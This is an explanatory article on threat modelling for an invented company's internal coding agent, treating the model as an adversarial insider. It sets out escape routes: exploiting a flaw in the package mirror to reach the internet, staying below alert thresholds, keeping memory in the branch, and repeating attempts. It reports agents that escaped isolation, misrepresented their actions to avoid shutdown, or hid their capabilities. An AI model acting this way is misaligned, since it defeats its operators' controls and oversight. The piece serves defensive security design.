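# Finding the model-capability assumptions in AI security designs by threat modelling

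## Security design documents, threat models and the example used here

Threat modelling means working through a description of a system, ideally before anyone has built it, to find how it could fail or be abused. Software engineers have done this systematically since around 2000. Some companies now run AI models that write code, install software and use internal services with little supervision, and they write security designs for these systems much like those they would write for a payroll database. Such a design often works only if the model cannot do certain things, such as finding an unknown flaw in server software or writing a harmful change that a reviewer would approve. Designers seldom write that condition down. A capability assumption is a statement that the model cannot do a given thing, on which a protective measure depends. Threat modelling is one way to find the capability assumptions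 that a design leaves unstated.

### What a design document contains

A security design document describes what a system does, what in it needs protection and which measures will protect it. The format varies a good deal between organisations, but Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives a fairly typical list of what reviewers need in writing. They need the system's functions, the roles of the people and programs that use it, the kinds of data it handles and the real-world consequences of a failure. They also need an overview of the architecture, showing the system's parts and the data that moves between them, and a list of assets. An asset is anything of value that an attacker might target, such as passwords and cryptographic keys, machine learning models and their training data, or less tangible things like customer trust.

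The designers then add controls to this description. Controls are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit a harmful action. This part is often thin. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) judged that the security sections required in every internet standards document had historically been rather weak.

Three kinds of control carry most of the weight in the example below.

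NIST, the US standards agency, defines access control as the process of granting or denying specific requests to use information and computing services or to enter a building. In software, each person or program usually has an account with permissions. Designers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an account only the permissions its work requires. NIST's text on the principle, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, applies it to running programs as well as people, so it already covers an AI agent with its own account.

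In code review, somebody other than the author reads a proposed change to the software and approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* includes a more general form of this idea among its recommended protections: human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Unlike the other two kinds of control, review depends for its strength on what a person notices.

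Network segmentation limits which machines can communicate with each other. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes it as dividing a network into segments, each of which groups related resources and acts as its own network. Devices or software at the edge of a segment let some connections through and refuse others. A common use is to separate the machines on which engineers develop software from the ones that serve customers, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot simply move on to the next. The guide advises anyone choosing a segmentation method to understand how an adversary could bypass it, and to at least monitor any bypass they cannot block.

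### Threat models and the four questions

People use "threat model" in two senses. The broader one covers a whole analysis and its results. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy.

Rescorla and Korver use the phrase more narrowly. For them, a threat model describes the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has, including the attacker's information, computing power and control of the system. It identifies the threats that the designers care about and explicitly rules others out of scope, since nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. Their example is the usual threat model for the internet, which assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between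 two computers but has not compromised either computer. An engineer who adopts that model knows that the resulting design does not defend against an attacker who has compromised one of the computers.

The best-known outline for threat modelling in the broader sense is a set of four questions from Adam Shostack, a consultant who led the design of an earlier threat-modelling tool at Microsoft. He refined the questions' wording between 2006 and 2014 and is particular about it, as he explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

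1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, usually with a picture. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it draws a team into re-examining everything that already exists.
2. "What can go wrong?" The plain phrasing lets people without security training answer. Specialists often add a checklist here such as STRIDE, which covers six types of threat, or an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into steps.
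3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. Most controls in a design document are answers to this question.
4. "Did we do a good job?" At first this was a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and had found some threats. It grew to cover whether the work was effective and worth the effort.

The Manifesto changed the last question to ask whether the job was "good enough". Shostack, who co-wrote it, has some sympathy for that version but points out that it is hard to tell what would be good enough. This is a real difficulty with hidden assumptions. When a team answers the third question with a control and judges it sufficient, they are assuming something about what the attacker can do. If the team doesn't write that assumption down, nobody can check it when they reach the fourth question.

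### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

The picture used to answer the first question is most often a data flow diagram. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) covers 20 projects that the security firm Toreon ran for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. In every project, the participants modelled the system in a group session, typically by drafting a data flow diagram on a whiteboard, and an expert tidied the result afterwards.

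Shostack + Friends Blog's *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* reduces the drawing to five symbols:

- a rounded rectangle for a process, which is a running program;
- a plain rectangle for an external entity, a person or a piece of code outside the team's control;
- a pair of parallel lines for a data store;
- an arrow for each flow of data between these;
- a closed shape with a dashed or dotted outline for a trust boundary.

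Every element gets a label. Microsoft's guidance on design review recommends also labelling the arrows with the type of data and the protocol that carries it.

A trust boundary separates parts of the system that the designers trust to different degrees, such as a private network and the public internet, or a container (an isolated environment for running a program) and its host machine. The dashed lines that mark these boundaries show a reviewer where to look. A request that crosses one often needs a check on who sent it and whether they are allowed to make it, and data that crosses one may need to be treated as untrusted. If an arrow is missing from the diagram, the reviewer has no prompt to make these checks. Microsoft's training page *Data-flow diagram elements* warns that a team risks releasing a system with vulnerabilities if it leaves parts of that system out of the diagram.

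### The example design

The example used here is an invented company that runs an internal coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code to complete programming tasks from engineers. The security part of the agent's design document is six sentences long.

- S1: The agent runs under a service account that can read all repositories and write only to its own branch.
- S2: Deployment credentials sit in a store that this account cannot read.
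- S3: One human engineer approves every change before merging.
- S4: The agent's containers have no route to the internet.
- S5: Packages come through an internal mirror, the only service the segment can reach.
- S6: The system keeps activity logs for 30 days, and staff read them when an alert fires.

A service account is an account for a program. A repository holds a project's source code and history, and a branch is a separate line of changes within it. Merging adds those changes to the main branch, from which the company releases its software. Deployment credentials are the keys that allow a release to go live. Packages are ready-made pieces of software, mostly public, and a mirror is a company server that supplies copies of them.

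S1 and S2 are access control, S3 is code review, and S4 and S5 are network segmentation. S6 is logging, which can help staff detect or reconstruct a harmful action but does not stop it.

The data flow diagram shows the agent as a process inside a dashed box that marks its container. A larger dashed box surrounds the network segment in which the container runs. The main branch and the credential store each have their own box, because the agent may not change the branch or read the store. The last box separates the company's network from the internet. The arrows are as follows.

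| Flow | What passes | Trust boundary it crosses | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to agent | Programming tasks | Segment, container | None |
| Repositories to agent | Source code | Container | S1 |
| Agent to its own branch | Proposed changes | Container | S1 |
| Agent's branch to main branch | Changes that an engineer has approved | Main branch | S3 |
| Credential store to deployment process | Deployment credentials | Credential store, segment | S2 |
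| Agent to mirror, and back | Package requests; packages | Container, segment | S5 |
| Mirror to internet, and back | Requests for new packages; packages | Company network | None |
| Agent to log store | Records of activity | Container | S6 |
| Log store to staff | Log entries, after an alert | Segment | S6 |

Drawing the arrows shows that if the mirror really is the only service the segment can reach, the agent cannot reach the repositories, the log store or the machines that run the model unless they are all inside the segment. The worked examples place them there, and read S5 as a limit on connections that start inside the segment and lead out of it. The location of the credential store is also unspecified. If it were outside the segment, both S2 and S5 would protect it, so the examples take the less favourable case and put it inside. Real documents often have gaps like these. Microsoft's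 guidance on AI systems says that threat modelling only works on the system as it actually operates, which design documents tend to simplify.

### What S5 leaves out

On a quick reading, S5 is a configuration assumption, which is a statement about how a system is set up. An engineer can check it by reading the firewall rules and trying to open connections from inside a container, and S5 might pass every check of that kind.

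The company wrote S5 to keep the agent off the internet. S4 removes the direct route, but the mirror needs its own internet connection to fetch new packages. (Staff could load them by hand, though nothing in S5 suggests that they do.) The agent can therefore send requests to a program that can send requests to the outside world. The isolation holds only as long as the mirror does nothing except supply packages, whatever the agent sends it. Like other software, mirror software has flaws, including some that nobody has found yet. An agent able to find and exploit the right one could reach the internet with every firewall rule still in force. S5 therefore keeps the agent off the internet only if the model cannot find and exploit such a flaw.

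That is a claim about the model, although the word "model" does not occur in S5. Even if the network stays the same, how well the mirror works as a barrier depends on the model. It is a good barrier against a model that can barely write a working script. But if the model finds unknown flaws in server software, the barrier may be gone even though S5 still describes the network accurately.

S5 contains a threat model in Rescorla and Korver's narrower sense, one that puts any attacker able to compromise the mirror out of scope. Rescorla and Korver wanted such exclusions to be stated explicitly. S5 makes this one by omission, quite possibly without anybody noticing, since sentences like it probably come from designs for build servers, whose scripts weren't written to look for flaws. Microsoft's guidance on design review tells teams to challenge their security assumptions and gives four examples,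 including that open-source components contain no malicious code and that all authenticated users mean well. All four concern the soundness of a component or the way people will behave, and none is an assumption that somebody is unable to do something.

An assumption like the one under S5 has failed in practice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a software repository tool.

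OpenAI's later account of its network controls is a useful comparison with S5. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI designed these controls so that one compromise, of a workload or a supporting service, does not by itself open the way to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI's engineers assumed that something like the mirror might be compromised, and designed for what happens next. A capability assumption remains, because the wording covers a single compromise and leaves open what follows if an agent manages two in a row. But a reader can now identify that assumption and ask for evidence about it. The post contains no test results showing whether the controls perform as designed.

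### Where the methods come from

Most of the techniques used here are old. Data flow diagrams date from the 1970s, and security engineers later added trust boundaries to them. Yskout and colleagues trace systematic threat modelling to Microsoft's STRIDE approach, about twenty years before their paper. Shostack dates the main period of Microsoft's work on threat modelling to roughly 1999 to 2012.

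These methods were applied to AI later, and at first they mostly treated the model as the target. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) covers threats including poisoned training data, inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification, and theft of the model through repeated queries. In each case a person outside the model does the harm. Microsoft's more recent guidance covers agents that call tools and start workflows by themselves, and recommends protections that account for the possibility that a model misunderstands what people want. OpenAI's 2026 post goes further, describing security measures that limit what an AI system can reach and continuous testing of those limits against simulated attacks.

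Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries, STRIDE and attack trees are established practice, and so is writing down assumptions. Treating the model as the attacker and asking which of its abilities would defeat each control seems to be a recent combination. It joins security engineering to AI evaluation by tracing a control's failure to a named capability, and then to a specific test of the model. No published standard appears to cover the whole process.

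## What a capability assumption is and how to recognise an unstated one

The short definition of a capability assumption is enough to find the gap in S5, but it is too loose to test. "The model cannot get through the mirror" leaves open how obscure a flaw the model would have to find, with what tools and in how many tries. A fuller form has five slots:

> Control C achieves objective O only if the model lacks capability K at level L under conditions E.

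For S5, the slots fill up as follows.

- C is the segment's firewall, with the mirror as the only way out.
- O is that the agent does not reach the internet.
- K is finding and exploiting flaws in server software.
- L is the difficulty of the flaw, in this case one that nobody has published.
- E is what the model has to work with, such as the tools in its container, the time it has, the number of attempts, and perhaps the mirror's source code.

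The level also depends on how quickly the company updates the mirror. A model has to find an unpublished flaw if updates are prompt, but it can use a published one if the company is months behind. Using a published flaw is much easier, and the design then only works if the model can't do even that. Slow patching therefore makes the assumption stronger, meaning that fewer models satisfy it.

K must be described without mentioning C. "The model lacks the ability to defeat the mirror" is true more or less whenever the control works, so it adds nothing. "Only if" means that lacking K is necessary for C to work, but not sufficient. A model without K may still reach the internet because somebody mistyped a firewall rule.

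### The same idea in requirements engineering

Requirements engineers worked out most of this logic in the 1990s. Pamela Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, including what it means to refine a requirement. Their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" separates three kinds of statement, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, reproduces the definitions. A requirement (R) expresses what the customer wants from the project. A specification (S) describes behaviour that engineers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption (D), describes the surrounding world as it is, whatever the engineers build. The three should fit together like this:

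D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left. The specification alone is usually not enough.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula with a city that wants to charge a dollar for entry to its parks. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying and that anybody who has paid may enter. The specification covers a turnstile, which unlocks when people have put in more coins than the barrier has made turns. The turnstile could do this perfectly and the city could still lose money, because people can climb. D therefore has to include that the fence is too tall for anyone to jump over and too deep for anyone to burrow under. This is a capability assumption about park visitors. (The slides list it as a fact about the fence, but a fence is only too tall *for* somebody.)

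In the example design, R is the requirement that the agent stays off the internet. S4 and S5 are part of the specification, because an engineer can implement them with firewall rules. D should include the claim that the model cannot find a usable flaw in the mirror, but the document omits it.

Design documents make the omission harder to see because they tend to put everything in the indicative mood. Zave and Jackson use that mood for domain assumptions, which describe how things are, and distinguish them from requirements and specifications, which express how somebody wants things to be. "The agent's containers have no route to the internet" reads like a fact about the world, but it is an instruction to whoever sets up the network.

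When R does not follow, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible faults: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the designers are not assuming enough about the environment. Adding an assumption is the easiest fix on paper, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

For a security analysis, it is safer to put an AI agent in the environment, with the park visitors, because the company cannot count on a model to follow a specification. The agent fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since the company is installing it and it would therefore seem to belong to the system. Godfrey and colleagues do allow people to be part of a system, provided the designers accept that those people will not behave as specified.

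Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, divides D into domain properties, which hold because of natural laws, and domain hypotheses, which describe the world but may turn out false. His example of a hypothesis is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. A capability assumption is a domain hypothesis. Nobody can negotiate or enforce it, and he warns that assumptions tend to be volatile as the world around a system changes. A company running an AI agent can cause such a change itself by installing a newer model.

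### Trust assumptions

Haley, Laney and colleagues (2005) applied this way of thinking to security in *Using trust assumptions with security requirements*. An analyst who checks a security requirement keeps finding that whether it is met depends on something else. Encryption depends on keys, for instance, and the keys depend on administrators. Each time, the analyst can widen the analysis or stop and record a decision, called a trust assumption, to trust the next thing in the chain. For example, an analyst who needs computers to run for eight hours after a power failure will probably trust the maker of the backup generators not to have left an attacker a way to control them, and will stop the analysis there.

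Their case study was Secure Electronic Transaction, a standard for paying by card online. They began with four trust assumptions. They judged two of them, about who uses the customer's computer and whether others can see the data on it, too risky to accept. The standard's own message diagram contradicted a third, that the merchant could not learn the customer's account details. That left only the assumption that the encryption keys were sound. This is the researchers' own demonstration on a single standard, but it is encouraging that they exposed three bad assumptions just by writing them down, without an experiment.

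A trust assumption is often about a component. For S5, it might be that the mirror software has no exploitable flaws, whereas the capability assumption is that the model cannot find and exploit one. Either assumption, if true, would keep the agent off the internet. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that engineers must assume that any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. If he is right, S5 has to rely entirely on the capability assumption. Haley and colleagues also treat trust as a yes-or-no matter, which works poorly for a capability. A model might exploit a published flaw in an afternoon but fail to find a new one in a month, so the definition needs L and E.

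### Rely/guarantee conditions

A designer can also state what a system will still achieve if an assumption about the attacker fails. One way to do this comes from rely/guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones developed in the early 1980s for programs that run at the same time and share data. A rely condition records the designer's assumptions about outside interference with a program, and a guarantee condition limits the program's own interference with others.

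In *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*, Yatapanage and Jones (2024) applied the method to attackers. They studied the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, in which two parties exchange three encrypted messages and return each other's nonces (numbers generated for a single use) as evidence of who they are. People accepted the protocol as correct for 18 years before Gavin Lowe found an attack on it.

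The two researchers argue that the protocol achieves a strong result if four conditions hold: only the intended recipient can read a message, every nonce is new, participants do not pass nonces on to third parties, and participants do not lie about who they are. Lowe's attack left the encryption intact but violated the assumption that all participants would be honest, which concerns their behaviour rather than their capabilities.

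Lowe's correction adds the sender's identity to the reply. Yatapanage and Jones describe the corrected protocol in two layers. If both parties are honest, each confirms the other and they share two secrets. Under the weaker assumption that only the party who starts the exchange is honest, the protocol achieves less, but in the situation Lowe found, that party notices the mismatch and stops. The paper is explicitly an experiment in ways of writing specifications. It works through one protocol by hand, so it does not show that the method scales to a company's network.

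Still, the layered form helps in reading S5, which has only one layer. If that layer fails, the only remaining protection is the chance that an alert fires under S6. A second layer might restrict the mirror itself to a short list of package sites, but it would bring its own assumptions. OpenAI's network controls, which account for the compromise of one service, include a layer of this kind.

### Four kinds of assumption

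Only some of the assumptions behind a design concern the model's abilities. It helps to sort them, because each kind needs different evidence.

| Kind | What it concerns | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do | The model cannot find and exploit an unpublished flaw in the mirror (S5) | Tests in which the model does its best |
| Propensity | What the model will try to do | The agent will not search the repositories for passwords that engineers left in the code (S1) | Observation of its behaviour in tests and in use |
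| Configuration | How the company has set up the system | The containers have no route to the internet (S4) | Inspection, and attempts to connect |
| Human performance | What people will notice or do | The engineer reads each change closely enough to see harm in it (S3) | Exercises with planted faults |

Any current coding model can search text for passwords, so nobody could defend S1 by claiming that the agent is unable to. If the repositories contain passwords, the company is relying on the agent not to look for or use them. That may be reasonable, but a record of good behaviour is evidence about the agent's propensity and provides little evidence about what it could do if it tried.

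A stronger control sometimes replaces one kind of assumption with another. Godfrey and colleagues point out that traffic lights prevent collisions only if drivers obey them and cars work. To make that assumption unnecessary, they suggest steel walls that pop up on red. Safety then depends less on whether drivers are willing to stop and more on what a car can break through. They add that everything still depends on working hardware and power.

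Searching a design document for "can" and "cannot" is a poor way to find capability assumptions. S1, S2 and S5 all contain one of these words, but each time it refers to a permission or a network route. The search would find three configuration assumptions and none about the model's abilities.

S3 is harder to classify than the table suggests because it depends on both a human-performance assumption and a capability assumption. Whether the engineer spots a harmful change depends on how carefully they read and how well the model has disguised it. A result about reviewers therefore holds only for changes about as deceptive as the ones in the exercise.

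### The negation test

To find a capability assumption that nobody has written down, suppose that the model *can* do the thing and ask whether the control still holds. In steps:

1. Write the objective as an outcome, separately from the mechanism. For S4 this is "the agent does not reach the internet", not "the containers have no route".
2. Name a capability without mentioning the control.
3. Suppose that the model has it, start from the system as the document describes it, and work out what could happen.
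4. If the objective fails, write down the assumption, with its level and conditions. If the objective survives, try another capability.

S6 is a good control to practise on because logging seems unrelated to the model's abilities. Its objective is for staff to find out about a harmful action while the records still exist. Suppose the model can do harm through a series of actions that each look like ordinary work. The system records them all and keeps the records for 30 days, but no alert fires, so nobody reads them. The objective fails, which means S6 depends on the model being unable to stay below the alert threshold while doing harm. By contrast, an ability to write unusually fast sorting code would not affect the objective, so it gives no assumption to record.

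Step 3 says "start from" because configuration assumptions can depend on capability assumptions, so they need the test as well. For example, an engineer who confirms on Monday that the containers have no route to the internet has checked S4 only for that day. S4 will stay true only if the agent is unable to change the routes.

Requirements engineers use a related technique in KAOS, a method that starts from a system's goals. They look for obstacles, which are conditions that may prevent a goal from being achieved. Applying this idea to one model ability at a time, at a stated level and under stated conditions, combines existing ideas and is not a published standard.

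The test has two weaknesses. It shows that a control depends on an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. It can also only reveal assumptions about capabilities that somebody thinks to suppose. If the designers supposed that the model could do anything, every control would fail and they would learn nothing, so they need a more disciplined way to list capabilities.

### Three harder cases

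**A limit set by cryptography.** Suppose the company encrypts the deployment credentials, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. By the negation test, this control rests on a capability assumption, because it would fail if the model could break the cipher. The assumption is unusual because being clever does not speed up guessing. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly ten trillion years to get through them all. A mathematical shortcut or a radically different kind of computer could still defeat the cipher. Yatapanage and Jones include "Brute force attacks are not economic" in their list of assumptions worth stating. The evidence for it comes from mathematics and the price of computing, so testing the model would add very little.

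This applies to the cipher alone. Yatapanage and Jones note that encryption also introduces assumptions about the keys, for instance that no user can read another's secret key. The software around a cipher is ordinary software, and even a formal proof about software covers only what its authors modelled. Böhme's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and a 200,000-line proof that it keeps information confidential. Four years after the proof, the Spectre flaw violated that guarantee, because the proof had not accounted for secrets leaking through the time a computer takes. A design that includes the statement "the credentials are encrypted" therefore needs at least two entries, one for the cipher, which is very safe, and one for everything that handles the key.

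**"The agent does not know the system exists."** Designers might say this of the credential store, but it contains two assumptions. The first, about configuration, is that nothing the agent can read mentions the store. Somebody can check this by searching, and in the example design the check may well fail, because S1 lets the agent read all repositories, and deployment scripts often name the services they use. The second, about capability, is that the model cannot discover the store by exploring the network or by guessing that a company like this one probably has one. That is a strong assumption, since finding a service is usually much easier than breaking into it.

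The negation test then shows whether the design depends on the agent's ignorance. Suppose the agent finds out about the store. If S2's permissions still keep it from reading the credentials, its ignorance added little protection and the designers can delete the sentence. If ignorance was the only protection, the control has failed. Haley and colleagues cite an older version of the same mistake, in which software companies put secrets in their programs, assuming that nobody hostile would run them.

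**Speed and number of attempts.** Suppose staff respond to an alert within an hour. S6 can then limit the damage only if the model needs more than an hour to do serious harm after setting off the alert. A model with the same skills as its predecessor could break this assumption by working faster. An entry that leaves time out of E is therefore incomplete.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

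1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in a hundred attempts, 63% in a thousand, and over 99% in five thousand. Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that fails in the same way each time gains less from repetition, and one that learns from its failures gains more. "The model can hardly ever do this" is therefore two claims, one about the success rate and one about the number of attempts. The company can control the number of attempts, for example by suspending the service account after five failures. The example design doesn't limit attempts or specify how many copies of the agent run at once.

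### How people state assumptions in practice

The best evidence on how people state assumptions comes from Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*. They collected 96 threat models, 91 by master's students and five by experts, and classified all 640 assumptions in them. All the models were of the same system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips.

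The students used 58% of their assumptions to rule out threats, and the experts used 73.7% of theirs. Assuming that "encryption keys are stored safely", for example, rules out a whole group of threats. Most assumptions (70% of the students' and 58% of the experts') stated a condition without mentioning the threats it affected, which makes it hard to know what to reconsider if the condition turns out to be false.

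Only about 5% of the assumptions referred to the attacker implicitly and 4% explicitly. One of the implicit ones was that trained employees all have strong passwords which they keep in their heads. This describes employees, but it also implies that an attacker cannot guess or otherwise obtain a password. Van Landuyt and Joosen consider it a problem to leave attackers' capabilities informal or implicit, because these change, and something infeasible today may become possible. They recommend modelling attackers explicitly.

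The share of assumptions that depended on what an attacker can do is probably much higher than 9%, but the study did not measure it. For example, "Passwords are encrypted" doesn't mention an attacker, yet the encryption is only useful if the attacker cannot decrypt the passwords. The study also could not count assumptions that people made but never wrote down. It does show that people describe the system far more often than the adversary when they write assumptions, and 85% of the students said that specifying assumptions was difficult.

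The study is also limited to one application, and participants worked on paper for two and a half hours, which may have encouraged them to exclude threats quickly. The experts contributed only 38 assumptions, too few for a firm comparison with the students. The researchers left out two of the six STRIDE categories, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have), and told participants to consider only threats from outside the system. An AI agent with its own service account starts inside the system, and elevation of privilege is one of the more obvious worries about it, so the results may not apply well to such agents. Both data sets can be downloaded from Van Landuyt (2024), in *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling*, so a researcher could run the negation test on all 640 assumptions and count how many depend on the attacker being unable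 to do something.

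## Treating the model as an adversarial insider

The negation test only reveals capabilities that somebody thinks of, and people think of them more easily with an opponent in mind. An adversarial insider is an actor with legitimate access who is assumed to work against the system's owner. In the example design, the agent is the insider. The analysts let it keep everything the design grants it, including read access to all repositories. They then suppose that it is trying to get the deployment credentials, reach the internet or slip a harmful change into a release, and ask what would still stop it.

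Treating the model as an adversarial insider is a worst-case assumption for the analysis, not a claim about the model's motives. The company may have good evidence that its agent behaves well, but the analysts set that evidence aside during the exercise to find out what else the design depends on.

### From human insiders to models

The idea comes from the study of employees who abuse their access. *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat*, which presents a simulation model of the problem, lists their motives as money trouble, greed and the wish to impress a new employer. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* collects insiders' methods from real cases in healthcare, finance and technology. Intel's *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (2015) describes attacks through "caricatures", such as the spy who impersonates a coworker, because people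 grasp a character more easily than a technical description.

In *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (2010), Bishop, Engle and colleagues compared five definitions of "insider" and found that they differed but all drew on some mixture of access, knowledge and trust. They concluded that there is no sharp line between insiders and outsiders, and that attackers instead differ in the degree and type of access they have. They also separated the question of who is able to attack from the psychological question of who is likely to, because somebody who is able to attack may never do so. The adversarial-insider stance applies the first question to a model.

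Security reviewers had begun to treat models as adversarial insiders by 2024. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security firm NCC Group, sets out a method called Models-As-Threat-Actors. It advises designers to consider language models potential threat actors and to deny them any asset they would not give a threat actor. The reason is mainly that outsiders can manipulate the model, since most of the attacks described involve an outsider feeding it text.

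People from personnel security reached a similar conclusion. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as a person whose potentially harmful conduct breaks the trust an organisation has placed in them, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Martin, who once ran the British government body that advises on protective security, had outlined the argument with Mercer earlier that year in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), urges the US government to extend its insider-risk programmes to models, because most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel".

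The subject has since reached a research agenda. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe 18 priority areas, one of which is threat modelling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them. They propose four projects in this area:

- a catalogue of the ways an agent could attack, separating what agents can do and humans cannot from the reverse;
- threat models that vary with who is directing the agent and what kind of organisation runs it;
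- exercises in which security teams try out hostile scenarios in a controlled environment;
- standard tests of how easily somebody can manipulate an agent into an attack.

The area ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The importance scores came from a workshop of 14 invited experts, so small differences in rank mean little. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security assessments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the market for these services. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether this commercial interest had influenced the paper.

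### An actor profile for the example agent

An actor profile resembles Intel's caricatures but is plainer. It lists what the opponent has to work with, one item per line. The example design doesn't specify several of these items, so the profile below takes the less favourable reading of each, as the worked examples did for the location of the credential store.

| | The agent | A human engineer at the same company |
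|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the segment, in a container | In the office, with a laptop and a door pass |
| Credentials | A service account that reads all repositories and writes to one branch (S1) | Usually fewer repositories, but also email, meetings and whatever access has built up over the years |
| Knowledge of the system | Anything written in the repositories | A small part of the code, plus how colleagues work and who checks what |
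| Skills | Unknown until somebody tests them, and liable to change with each new model | Roughly known from interviews and past work, and slow to change |
| Time | Day and night | Spare moments in a working day |
| Parallel copies | As many as the company starts; the design sets no limit | One |
| Memory between runs | Not specified, but notes left in the branch would survive | Continuous |
| Coordination | Copies that share an account can read one another's notes | Requires a colleague, who may refuse or report it |

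Most of these lines supply the conditions (E) in a capability assumption. The exception is the skills line, which the analysts vary. They suppose one skill after another, keep the rest of the profile fixed, and see which controls fail. Insider-threat analysis is established practice, but using a model's profile this way to find capability assumptions combines existing pieces.

The memory line shows why it helps to go through the profile slowly. The agent can write to its branch and read it, so a fresh copy could pick up where an earlier one stopped, even though nobody designed the branch as a memory. Memory also gives outsiders more time to do damage. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

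Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That may fairly describe the possible harm, but it is misleading for anyone choosing controls, because models and human insiders differ on nearly every line of the table. Gekker and colleagues explain that security frameworks tend to expect either many users with little access or a few trusted people with a lot. Agents can be numerous and also have a lot of access.

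Some of the differences favour the owner. Without a person's help, an agent cannot plug in a USB device, follow somebody through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. If the company required an engineer to press a physical button before each release, the agent could not press it. The company would still be assuming that the model could not talk the engineer into pressing it.

### Which insider defences carry over

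*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Three of the usual defences against human insiders have much less basis when the insider is an agent.

Vetting is the clearest case. Employers check an applicant's identity, criminal record and work history, and Martin and Mercer find that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system. They suggest looking instead at where a model comes from, what data its developer trained it on and how it scores in tests of honesty. This information is useful, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do at one particular company. It also stops applying when the company installs a new model behind the same service account, which in effect replaces the employee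 and gives the successor the same access without new checks.

Deterrence doesn't transfer well either, because it relies on people expecting to suffer if caught. Martin and Mercer's nearest equivalent is deterring the outsiders who might manipulate an AI system. The company can suspend the agent's account, but it has no good reason to expect the threat of suspension to improve the model's behaviour. The agencies' guidance even mentions agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown.

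An insider's limited attention protects a company more than its security designers may realise. A dishonest engineer has a job to do, gets tired and can try only so many things before somebody notices. Gekker and colleagues describe agents that run thousands of parallel probes without fatigue. A control that works mostly because nobody would bother to try every way in offers little protection against such agents.

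A related problem affects approval by a second person, which protects against one bad employee because two people seldom make the same mistake. According to Gekker and colleagues, this protection fails if both parties are agents, since models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots. S3 avoids the problem by requiring a human engineer's approval, but would lose that advantage if the company handed approvals to another agent.

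In return, the owner has an advantage that no employer has over an employee. Everything the agent does passes through the company's computers, so the company can keep a full record of it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to log agents' actions and outcomes and to have a way to interrupt or halt the agents. The example company uses only part of this advantage, because under S6 it deletes the logs after 30 days and reads them only after an alert.

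A company can also restart an agent from a known state, which it cannot do with an employee. For the example agent, a clean restart would have to include wiping the branch.

Models are also easier to test repeatedly than employees are. An employer can plant a temptation to test an employee's honesty only a few times before the employee catches on, but testers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. Martin and Mercer note that language models are endlessly patient and that testers can run large numbers of automated tests very quickly. The results should still be treated with caution, because the agencies say in their guidance that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities.

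### The argument for the stance

Put as premises, the case for assuming a hostile agent runs as follows.

1. The agent has legitimate access to things of value. S1 makes this true by design.
2. That access is enough for some harmful actions, and flaws in software may make others possible.
3. The company cannot rule out that the agent will take one of these actions, whether because of a misdirected goal, a mistake or somebody else's instructions.
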